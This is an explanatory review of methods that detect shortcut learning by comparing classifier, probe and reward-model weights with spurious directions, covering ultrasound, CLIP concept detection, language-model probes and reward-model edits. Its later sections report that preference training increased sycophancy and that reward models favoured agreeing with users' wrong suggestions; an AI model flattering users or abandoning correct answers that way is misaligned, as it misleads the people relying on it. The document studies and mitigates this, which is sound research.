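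Studies comparing accuracy across groups of patients and images have had mixed results. Sejer, Pegios and colleagues (2026), in *The Combined Use of Cervical Ultrasound and Deep Learning Improves the Detection*, evaluated a deep learning model on 7,862 cervix images from 4,224 pregnancies at 19 Danish hospital sites. Its AUROC was 75, compared with 67 for cervical length, and it did better than cervical length in every subgroup they examined. *The Cervix in Context* (2026), however, found that a deep learning model for this task was more sensitive to imaging-related attributes than cervical length was, while cervical length lost most accuracy across physiological and patient-related groups. Neither result shows whether SA-SonoNet uses a scanner shortcut, because accuracy can also differ between machines when some produce clearer images. The second result is still a reason not to treat the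 weak scanner cosine as conclusive.

### Whether low alignment rules out a shortcut

The revised paper claims that low alignment rules out a shortcut, which is false even for a perfect scanner head. Its best evidence is the multi-task network trained on the full dataset. That network's scanner head was nearly perfect, so the low cosines cannot be due to a failure to find the scanner information, and the same procedure gave higher cosines on biased data. These results make heavy reliance on the scanner less likely in that network.

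As in the earlier example with two sensors, a network that averages its features, as SA-SonoNet does, can have weights at right angles to a decoding direction and still use the disturbance. Suppose its two features are risk + scanner and risk, where the scanner effect and the risk are independent and each have variance 1. The best scanner head has weights (1, −1). Their cosine with the network's weights, (1, 1), is 0, even though the network's score, 2 × risk + scanner, depends on the scanner. Projecting onto the principal components that cover 99% of the variance doesn't help, because both components are needed. The cosine between the network's weights and the carrying direction, (1, 0), is 0.71.

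Even the carrying direction can have a small cosine with the classifier's weights when reliance is substantial, because the cosine ignores how far the scanner moves the features. Suppose a classifier uses 2,048 uncorrelated features, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and a change of scanner moves each feature by half a unit. The total shift has a length of ½√2,048, or about 22.6. If its cosine with the weights is only 0.05, the change still moves the score by 22.6 × 0.05 = 1.13 standard deviations.

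A cosine of 0.05 can make a large difference to patients. If the average margin is 2 standard deviations when the scanner is uninformative, it becomes 2.57 for images from the expected scanner and 1.43 for the others. The error rates are then 0.5% and 7.6%. A significance test would not detect it, because 0.05 is below the 5% threshold for the largest cosine among 12 random pairs of vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

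## Finding unnamed shortcuts by comparing class weights with word embeddings

Measuring an ultrasound network's alignment with the scanner requires someone to suspect first that the scanner is a shortcut. Many shortcuts are harder to guess. If a classifier works in a space shared by images and text, such as CLIP's, a researcher can instead compare its class vectors with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and look for unexpectedly close matches. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents a revised version called BEE.

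### Training the layer and collecting phrases

The researchers freeze the image and text encoders and train only a linear layer on top. Each class vector starts at the text embedding of the class name. Training then moves it toward any image features that help separate the classes, including features of a spurious background.

After every update, the researchers rescale each class vector to length 1. The image embeddings also have length 1, so a class's score is the cosine between its vector and the image embedding, times a constant taken from CLIP. A class vector's raw projection onto a phrase embedding of length 1 also equals their cosine.

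A captioning model describes the training images, and a keyword extractor picks short phrases from the captions. For text datasets, the extractor works directly on the training texts. Many of these phrases mention the class, so a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, deletes those mentions, turning "bird sitting on a boat" into "boat". A second filter uses WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to remove broader and narrower terms for the class, such as "pelican" for birds.

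This left 294 phrases for Waterbirds, 280 for CelebA and 587 for CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled offensive or non-offensive. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers used only the WordNet filter, which left 368,170 phrases.

### Two scoring rules

A phrase can be close to every class vector, so its cosine with one class is not informative by itself. Both the preprint and the ICLR version of the paper by Păduraru and colleagues subtract the lowest cosine that the phrase has with any class. With c as the phrase's embedding,

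score(k, c) = w_k · c − (lowest w_j · c over all classes j)

The researchers' blog, on the bit-ml website, gives a different formula, which subtracts the highest cosine among the other classes:

score(k, c) = w_k · c − (highest w_j · c over all classes j other than k)

Both formulas cancel any component that all the class vectors share. With two classes, they also give the same positive scores. A phrase closer to class 1 has a score of (w₁ − w₂) · c for that class under either formula. This is the weight alignment of the difference vector multiplied by that vector's length. The length is the same for every phrase, so ranking phrases by score gives the same order as ranking them by weight alignment.

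With three classes the rules can disagree, as these invented cosines show:

| Phrase | Fire truck | Ambulance | Peafowl | Fire truck score, lowest subtracted | Fire truck score, highest rival subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| flashing lights | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The paper's rule ranks "flashing lights" first, while the blog's rule ranks "firefighter" first. A phrase scores high under the paper's rule if it favors fire trucks over at least one other class, but under the blog's rule it must favor them over every other class.

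Păduraru and colleagues say they want concepts specific to one class, and the blog's rule fits that aim better. It also fits how a classifier decides, since an image is labeled "fire truck" only if that class scores highest. But the blog's rule would miss flashing lights, which could still make the classifier mistake a peafowl for one of the two vehicles.

The last step is to decide how many phrases to report. The researchers drop the zero scores, sort the rest from high to low and smooth the curve. They then draw a straight line from the curve's first point to its last and cut the list where the curve is furthest below the line. For example, if the smoothed scores are 0.10, 0.09, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, the line passes through 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The gap is largest at the third score, so they would keep the first three phrases, ignoring a small correction for the smoothing window.

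The rule would keep the same three phrases if all five scores were a hundred times smaller, so it lists possible shortcuts even for a classifier that has none. For offensive comments, the published list starts with "hypocrisy" at 0.047 and ends with a sentence fragment at 0.0016. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how large the scores get by chance.

The Waterbirds lists are more convincing. The top phrases for "waterbird" are "swimming in the water" (0.115), "water lily" (0.109) and "boat in the water" (0.107), and the top phrase for "landbird" is "forest floor" (0.056).

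### Detection without counterexamples

Other methods look for shortcuts in a classifier's mistakes. B2T, for example, collects keywords that are common in the captions of misclassified validation images. This requires images on which the shortcut fails. If every waterbird in the validation set is on water, a classifier that uses only the background misclassifies none of them.

Without noise and minority groups, the two-feature example contains only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) all classify both points correctly, so error analysis cannot distinguish them, but their cosines with the background axis differ: 0, 0.71 and 1.

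The cosine still needs a background direction, which these two points cannot provide because bird and background always change together. Păduraru and colleagues get it from CLIP, which was trained earlier on captioned images. Those images presumably included many lakes without ducks, which are the counterexamples missing from this dataset.

To test this case, they removed all minority examples from the training and validation sets, then trained the linear layer with a penalty on the concepts their method had found. The penalty pulls each concept's cosines with the class vectors toward their average. With two classes, the penalty is zero when the difference between the class vectors is perpendicular to the concept, so it in effect penalizes weight alignment.

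On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.9% with the detected concepts and 46.6% with random phrases that had passed the filter. On CivilComments, the figures were 31.3% and 19.1%, compared with 18.6% for ordinary training. The random-phrase control shows that the penalty alone does not explain the gain.

On CelebA, however, worst-group accuracy was 10.4% with the detected concepts, 9.4% with random phrases and 9.6% with ordinary training. The method's published list for non-blond hair includes many phrases such as "man in the hat", so the method can identify gender as the spurious attribute. But penalizing the text vectors hardly helped. The penalty may have been too weak, or the text vectors may have missed most of the image features that indicate gender. The 57.9% on Waterbirds is also well below the more than 95% that Fel and colleagues reached by penalizing a direction estimated from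 image pairs, although they used a different network and their own version of the dataset.

### Prompts that name the detected concepts

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". Păduraru and colleagues added the detected concepts to these texts, for example "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and gave each class the score of its best-matching text. They did the same for the comments, using a text embedding model.

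| Dataset | Worst group, class name only | Worst group, concepts added | Average, class name only | Average, concepts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 35.2% | 50.3% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 73.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| CivilComments | 33.1% | 53.2% | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The gains were large on two datasets and negligible on CelebA, and average accuracy fell on all three. A likely reason for the gains is that the word "waterbird" alone suggests water, so it matches a waterbird in a forest badly. When the descriptions of both classes mention the forest, they differ only in the bird. A variation the researchers tested supports this explanation. When they paired each class only with its own concepts, so that waterbirds were always on water, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 16.7%. The cut-off rule also helped, giving 50.3% compared with 46.3% for taking the top 30 phrases.

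These results give little evidence about how much the trained layer relies on the concepts. The layer's weights only select the phrases, and the accuracies are those of a different classifier that uses text embeddings. Any method that produced phrases about forests and lakes could do well here, and keywords from B2T reached 48.1% on Waterbirds.

Păduraru and colleagues also used the concepts to divide the training images into groups for group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 70.0% to 81.9%, compared with 83.2% for groups based on B2T and 85.8% for the true groups. On CelebA, it rose from 54.2% to 88.4%, close to the 88.8% for the true groups. The method is therefore about as good as error analysis when counterexamples are available, and its advantage is on datasets that lack them.

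### Firefighters and fire trucks

The ImageNet experiment is a more direct test, because it changes the images. The top phrases for "fire truck" included "firefighter", which is not an ImageNet class. Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts, some with a detected concept and some without. They then classified the pictures with a CLIP model trained on ImageNet, which had 82.4% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

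| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Suspected wrong class with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The model never chose the suspected wrong class without the added concept. The researchers also inspected the pictures, because the generator sometimes drew a fire truck next to the firefighters. Adding people or food makes a picture more crowded and the animal smaller, which alone could lower accuracy, but crowding would not make the model label 93% of peafowl as fire trucks. The other two cases are weaker. The model classified more than half of the pictures with shrimp as neither the dog nor the lobster, and it recognized fewer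 than half of the hairless dogs even without the added concept.

The researchers chose these three cases from a very large set of results and left a full examination to later work. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find serious shortcuts, but not what share of the listed phrases are shortcuts.

### Similar words and similar images

The method shares the weakness of text vectors described earlier, since adding firefighters to a picture may not move its embedding along the vector for "firefighter". The class vectors also start at text embeddings, so the vectors for "fire truck" and "firefighter" may have a high cosine before training begins, because the words are close in meaning.

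Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for trucks, firefighters and wording, and the wording coordinate is zero for every image. The weight vector for the class "fire truck" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the embedding of the word "firefighter" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but a firefighter in a picture changes only the second coordinate, which has zero weight, so the classifier ignores firefighters. The starting weight on wording can remain after training, as can any other starting weight that never affects a score.

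Some published lists seem to reflect such word associations. The top phrase for "ballpoint pen" is "wearing a pilot", probably because Pilot is a brand of pen. The list for "bald eagle" includes rows of American flags, which could reflect either the photographs or an association between the words. The bit-ml blog describes shortcut learning as a drift of the class vector away from its starting point, but the score uses only the final vector. Computing the score before and after training would show which similarities training had added. Similarities present before training can still matter, though, since CLIP's original "fire truck" vector might already respond to pictures of firefighters.

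Păduraru and colleagues examined one known mismatch, which is that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. They moved the regions closer together by subtracting half of the gap. Worst-group accuracy with the added concepts fell slightly, from 50.3% to 48.7% on Waterbirds and from 73.1% to 72.7% on CelebA. This correction shifts all text vectors by the same amount, so the result doesn't show whether an individual phrase points in the right direction.

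### Class content that passes the filter

The score measures how strongly a phrase favors a class, and only the filter separates shortcuts from legitimate features. A good waterbird classifier should favor webbed feet, but the method would list "webbed feet" as a shortcut if the phrase passed the filter.

The two language models tested sometimes differed in which words they removed as part of the class. Llama reduced "yellow and black bird standing" to "standing", while GPT-3.5 kept "yellow and black standing". Plumage color is a core feature of a bird, so GPT-3.5 left class content in the phrase. This had little effect on the prompting experiment, where worst-group accuracy was 49.5% instead of 50.3%.

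The lists published by Păduraru and colleagues contain several likely errors of this kind, especially for ImageNet, where they used only WordNet, although they write that they did not see such errors at scale. "Osprey" is near the top for "bald eagle", and "kettle" for "coffeemaker". An osprey is neither a type of bald eagle nor a broader category, so it passes the filter, but the similarity may come from the hooked beak and broad wings that both birds share and that a classifier ought to use. "Stovetop maker", also listed for "coffeemaker", looks like "stovetop coffee maker" after the filter deleted "coffee". For offensive comments, "hate" and "troll" are arguably part of what the label means.

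The list also cannot include a shortcut that the captions never mention. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that CLIP's embeddings may lose low-level details of an image. For example, a general captioning model would probably not describe the noise pattern of an ultrasound scanner, so the pattern's absence from the list would be no evidence that a classifier does not rely on it.

### Linear layers and fully trained networks

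Engineers often fine-tune the whole network instead of training only a linear layer on frozen features. This changes the image features, so the text vectors may no longer match them. Paduraru and colleagues report that the shortcuts they found persist after full fine-tuning and transfer to other models.

The pictures of peafowl with firefighters misled many other ImageNet classifiers. All of them recognized nearly every peafowl without firefighters, but with firefighters, accuracy fell to 4.6% for AlexNet and 55.9% for a large vision transformer. A ResNet-50 scored 30.1% with an older set of weights and 80.1% with a newer set, so the shortcut depends on the training procedure as well as the dataset. These figures count only correct answers, so they don't show how often the other models chose "fire truck".

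Six of the networks came in two versions with the same pretraining, one with a linear layer trained on frozen features and one with every layer fine-tuned. The table compares their accuracies on the pictures with added concepts.

| Network | Peafowl with firefighters, linear layer | Peafowl with firefighters, full fine-tuning | Dog with shrimp, linear layer | Dog with shrimp, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
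| RegNet-Y 16GF | 78.3% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| RegNet-Y 32GF | 97.2% | 99.6% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| RegNet-Y 128GF | 90.8% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 72.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

The fully fine-tuned version did better with firefighters in four of the six pairs but worse with shrimp in five. Not every low figure is due to the shrimp, since the fine-tuned RegNet-Y 128GF recognized only 54.4% of the dogs when no shrimp were present. The fine-tuned versions also take larger images, so the training method is not the only difference. Still, a concept's effect on a linear layer is a poor guide to its effect on the fully fine-tuned network, which needs its own test with altered images.

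## Comparing probe directions inside language models

A language model's classification head takes input only from the last layer, so weight alignment gives no direct information about earlier layers. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, replaces the head with a second probe, which allows a comparison at every layer.

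### Two probes at every layer

A language model has one feature vector per token at each layer. Singh averages these vectors over the tokens of an input and fits two logistic-regression probes to the averages, one for the task label, with weights w_c, and one for the shortcut attribute, with weights w_s. The measure, which Singh calls correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE), is

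CDRE = |cos(w_c, w_s)|

Singh computes the cosine similarity between the two probes after every 10% of training. Singh chose this measure because it ignores the length of the probes' weights, which varies between layers and stages of training, and because it matches a training penalty, described below, that discourages alignment between the probes.

CDRE compares vectors from two classifiers that Singh added later, which play no part in the model's predictions. Replacing the model's head would therefore leave CDRE unchanged, as the table shows for the two-feature example with least-squares probes. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* instead compares attribute probes with the head that makes the diagnosis.

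| Weights of the head | Cosine with the background axis | Minority accuracy | CDRE, balanced probe data | CDRE, probe data with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 84% | 0 | 0.87 |
| (2, 1) | 0.45 | 67% | 0 | 0.87 |
| (1, 2) | 0.89 | 33% | 0 | 0.87 |

The value of 0.87 comes entirely from the confounding of probes described earlier.

The cosine similarity between two probes is more direct evidence about whether one could replace the other. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) examines this for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. It plots the AUROC a probe loses on another dataset against its cosine similarity with the probe trained on that dataset. The paper also compares sparse probes, in which most weights are zero. Sparse probes for three sets of factual questions shared more than 30% of their features and worked on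 one another's data, while most other pairs shared less than 15% and did not work on each other's data.

CDRE could still indicate reliance in a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the head, so a model that treats capital letters as a sign of negative sentiment might come to represent both along similar directions, though this would need to be tested experimentally.

### Capital letters, speaker prefixes and shared words

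Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, as two-class classifiers and studied three shortcuts. Two are artificial changes to SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In one, Singh put negative sentences in uppercase and positive ones in lowercase. In the other, Singh began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs that share many words are more likely to have the answer "yes", so a model can do well by measuring the overlap.

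The shortcut ratio is the share of training examples that follow the shortcut. Singh varied it from 0% to 99%, or to 100% for MNLI. The other examples are unaltered sentences in SST-2, but in MNLI they contradict the shortcut, so the neutral ratio there is 50% and training at 0% teaches the opposite rule. This may be why, at 0%, Llama did 17.1 points worse on shortcut-aligned MNLI examples than on balanced ones, although Singh attributes the gap to the balanced test set being easier.

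Each model was tested on two datasets, one in which every example followed the shortcut and a clean one in which the shortcut was absent or uncorrelated with the label. Singh calls the difference in accuracy the robustness gap.

The SST-2 runs used 2,000 training examples and 100 probe examples, and the MNLI runs used 10,000 and 500. A probe fitted with the usual penalty on squared weights is a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training data. The two SST-2 probes therefore lie in a space of at most 100 dimensions, even though Llama's feature vectors have 2,048 coordinates. Unrelated directions in 100 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08, and 5% of pairs exceed 0.2.

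Singh describes the SST-2 probe set as balanced, with a "50/50 shortcut mix", which leaves unclear whether uppercase was equally common among positive and negative sentences. If half the sentences were altered in the usual way, every uppercase sentence was negative, and the probes were confounded.

### Accuracy and alignment under strong bias

The capitalization shortcut lowered clean accuracy the most. Llama's fell from 93.2% without the shortcut to 49.0% at a ratio of 99%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama's 49.0% is no better than the accuracy of a classifier that used only letter case. SST-2 sentences are normally in lowercase, so such a classifier would label every clean sentence positive and be right about half the time.

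Much of the decline came at the highest ratio. Llama's gap was 14.4 points at 90%, 17.8 at 95% and about 51 at 99%. The number of unaltered training sentences fell from 100 at 95% to 20 at 99%.

The next table gives the results at 99%. The last column shows the approximate range of CDRE in the deep layers during training, from Singh's plots.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy | Robustness gap | CDRE |
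|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 49.0% | 51 points | 0.255–0.275 |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 60.2% | 39 points | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | about 70% | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 84.2% | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 81.1% | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 82.3% | 11 points | 0.06–0.11 |

Singh concludes that high alignment indicates harmful reliance and treats the speaker prefix as a negative control, because probes could read the prefix almost perfectly while CDRE stayed low and accuracy fell less. Capitalization fits this account in that it has the highest CDRE and the largest gaps, although Gemma has a higher CDRE than Llama but a smaller gap. The other rows fit it poorly. Llama's gap for the speaker prefix is twice its gap for word overlap, although the CDRE ranges are nearly the same. Across all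 six rows, the rank correlation between the midpoint of the CDRE range and the gap is 0.77, but it drops to 0.4 without the two capitalization rows.

The speaker-prefix values are also close to what unrelated directions would give with 100 probe examples, so small differences among them mean little.

Singh plots CDRE only for heavily biased training, so the plots cannot show whether it rises with the shortcut ratio. For capitalization, Llama's value varies by no more than 0.02 across the plotted checkpoints. Some of the alignment may predate fine-tuning, because people often write angry messages in capitals and a pretrained model could already represent capitals and negative sentiment along similar directions. Measuring CDRE before fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning on unaltered sentences, would test this.

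### Penalizing alignment

Singh then added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + 0.1 × alignment penalty

The penalty depends on the correlation between the projections w_c · z and w_s · z, where z is the average feature vector of the last layer. Singh refits the probes every 10 training steps after step 50.

This correlation differs from CDRE because it equals the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes, so it also depends on how often the label and attribute occur together. In the two-feature example with 95% agreement, the balanced probes are at right angles, but their projections have a correlation of 0.9/2 = 0.45. If Singh computes the penalty on the biased training examples, the penalty can change a model whose CDRE is already zero.

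The comparison includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model, then trains a second with five times the weight on the training examples the first got wrong. All runs used a shortcut ratio of 99% and 10,000 training examples.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, penalty | Clean accuracy, JTT | Gap, ordinary | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 30.2 | 20.3 |
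| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 13.0 | 2.6 |

The penalty lowered the final CDRE for capitalization from 0.2835 to 0.0738 in Llama and from 0.2253 to 0.0542 in Gemma. CDRE for the speaker prefix was already low without the penalty, at 0.0072 and 0.0085. Singh infers that CDRE can show in advance whether mitigation is worthwhile.

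The speaker-prefix rows only weakly support this. Llama's gap there is 14.0 points, almost as large as its gap for word overlap, so the shortcut was harmful even though CDRE was near zero. Mitigation also helped somewhat, since JTT reduced the gap to 11.9 points. Under capitalization, JTT had few errors to upweight because the first Llama model got only 7 of the 10,000 training examples wrong.

The final CDRE values also differ from those in the earlier plots. The speaker-prefix values are about a tenth of the plotted ones or less. For capitalization, Llama's value is above its plotted range and Gemma's is well below. The SST-2 models had five times as much training data in these runs, which could explain some of the difference, but the order of the two models has also reversed. Llama now has the higher CDRE and, once again, the model with the higher CDRE has the smaller gap. A threshold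 for "high" CDRE taken from one set of runs would not apply to the other.

The accuracy gains are a more serious concern because they are so uniform. The penalty raised clean accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases and lowered it by exactly 0.2 points in both speaker-prefix cases. If the four gains were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 points, the chance of all four agreeing to the first decimal place would be about one in a million. Singh does not explain the pattern.

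Repeated runs might have settled the matter, but Singh states that the random seed was 42 throughout. An appendix includes curves for three more seeds, but the curves are labeled "illustrative", so they may not come from real runs. They also cover only the ratio sweeps and the CDRE curves, so the evidence for the penalty's effect comes from one run per case. The drop in accuracy under strong bias is plausible and agrees with other work on shortcuts. The penalty's benefit needs independent replication before anyone relies on its size.

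Fel and colleagues tested a penalty on a language model's output instead of on a pair of probes. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Training this way on the data for the OLMo 3 models increased sycophancy, which they measured as how often a model changed its answer to a factual question after the user objected. A language model judge flagged sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones.

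Fel and colleagues estimated a sycophancy direction from differences of means and penalized its contribution to the preference score. In a 7B model, this kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving almost all the benchmark gains from preference training. The method also worked at 13B and 32B. Removing the training examples that most activated the direction had only a small effect.

They also computed the cosine between the sycophancy direction and the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses. The two were only weakly aligned, yet ordinary training on the same pairs made the model more sycophantic. As with CDRE, neither vector is a head, and a small cosine did not rule out the unwanted behavior.

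### Reward models and their heads

Preference training often uses a reward model, a language model that gives each response a score. Its head is usually a single weight vector, so researchers can compare that vector with directions for length or flattery instead of fitting a probe as a substitute for it.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) estimated directions for six properties from contrasting responses and computed their cosines with the heads of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Nadaf also added each direction to the features in varying amounts and recorded how fast the reward changed.

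| Property | Skywork cosine | Skywork reward slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 |

Skywork's feature vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so even its smallest cosine is about 16 standard deviations from zero. ArmoRM's cosines are much smaller, but Nadaf computed them using the average of 19 vectors as a stand-in for its head, whereas the model itself combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

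The slopes add little evidence beyond the cosines. For a linear head, the slope is the cosine times the length of the weight vector, so dividing the slope by the cosine should give that length. The quotient is almost constant for Skywork. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that longer or more flattering responses move the features along these directions.

The directions may also fail to isolate their intended features. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions have cosines of about 0.25 with Skywork's head. The six directions probably share a component that the head rewards, such as general response quality. If c is a true confidence direction and q is a quality direction, the measured confidence and hedging directions could be q + c and q − c, which can both align with a head that uses only q.

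In Nadaf's behavioral tests, Skywork gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic responses, the opposite of what the cosines suggest. But these tests used only two or three pairs of responses per property, too few to overturn or support the cosine results.

### Removing directions from the reward head

Editing a head to make its cosine with a direction zero tests whether the alignment mattered. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for length in five reward models. They estimated a unit vector p as the difference between the average features of verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, then removed each feature vector's component along p. For a linear head, this is the same as removing that component from the weights:

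w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

The next table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, and the other answers fewer than 190.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
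| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favored long answers, while the four newer models penalized them. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would hide this difference, which is the most important one between the models. The edit removed a single average direction, which evidently accounts for much of the length effect. It narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers in every model but left 3 to 6.4 points in the newer ones.

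The edit also carried over to new mathematics questions, for which Fein and colleagues estimated new directions from separate examples. When each model chose the best of 64 answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a broader benchmark, however, the edit using the original length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

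Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On one benchmark, Skywork-Qwen-8B abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after it. But the edit also made the model less likely to accept a right suggestion when its own answer was wrong, and that rate fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The agreement direction apparently carries useful information too, so high alignment with it would not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut.

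Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, removed several directions at once. They collected pairs of good and flawed responses. A flawed response might cite false authority or drop a necessary caveat. In the legal and policy pairs used for the edit, the good and flawed responses had almost the same average length. For each of three or four types of flaw, they averaged the feature differences over the pairs where the reward model had preferred the flawed response. Across eight reward models, removing these directions raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points and changed accuracy on the others by −1.9 to +4.4 points.

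The head's cosine with such a direction is always positive, because the direction averages feature differences from the selected pairs, each of which raises the score. This holds even if the model chose wrongly for unrelated reasons. The cosine is therefore not evidence of a shortcut here, although the improvement on new pairs can be.

All eight models also did best when the edit subtracted 1.1 to 2.5 times the aligned component, more than complete removal requires. In the two-feature example, subtracting 1.25 times the background weight turns (2, 1) into (2, −0.25), with a cosine of −0.12. Minority accuracy is then 87%, compared with 84% at a cosine of zero, but majority accuracy falls to 81%. The flawed responses correspond to minority examples, so tuning the edit on them favors overcorrection.

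To decide which properties to remove, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ranks properties such as length and confidence by their covariance with the reward on the new data and by how much removing each one changes the scores. It does not use the cosine for this because the same alignment can matter more on some data than on others. Unlike the cosine, both quantities depend on how much the property varies in the new data. Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for the top-ranked edit alone.

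## Networks with hidden layers and alignment during training

A reward head or classification head is linear, so one weight vector describes how it responds to its features. But a shortcut can also form in the layers before the head. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained networks in parallel that shared some blocks, while the remaining blocks learned from either clean or biased data. No block contributed much more than the others to the rise in errors on clean images. Shallow layers mostly strengthened the encoding of the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly lost core features. The cosine between the head's weights and the spurious direction therefore captures only part of this process.

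### Three substitutes for a single weight vector

The simplest network with a hidden layer has the output

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + a_pσ(w_p · x)

The network's output is the sum of a_j σ(w_j · x) over its neurons, where w_j is a neuron's input weights, a_j is its output weight, and σ(s) = max(0, s) is the ReLU function. A neuron is inactive when w_j · x is negative. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of a_j w_j over the active neurons. This vector is the gradient of the output at x. Other inputs can activate different neurons and so have different gradients, so the network has no single weight vector to compare with a spurious direction.

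Researchers use three substitutes:

| Substitute | What its alignment with the spurious direction measures |
|---|---|
| Input weights of one neuron | How strongly the attribute affects that neuron's activation, relative to other inputs |
| Gradient of the output at one input | How a small change in the attribute would affect the score for that input |
| Change in weights during fine-tuning | How fine-tuning changed one layer's response to the attribute |

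### Rescaling and cancellation

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and any constant by a positive number c, and dividing its output weight by c, leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Flat oceans* (2026) notes that this fails for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. For an input of 1, a GELU neuron with input and output weights of 1 gives 0.84, but doubling the input weight and halving the output weight gives 0.98.

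Suppose a neuron has input weights (0, 1) and an output weight of 0.1. Changing these to (0, 100) and 0.001 has no effect on the output, and the cosine with the background axis is 1 in both cases, as it should be. But a neuron with input weights (0, 1) and an output weight of 50 also has a cosine of 1, and it affects the score 500 times as much. The cosine therefore does not measure how much a neuron affects the score. The product |a|‖w‖, where a is the output weight and w is the vector of input weights, does reflect this and is unchanged by rescaling, so it is sensible to weight each neuron's cosine by this product when averaging over neurons.

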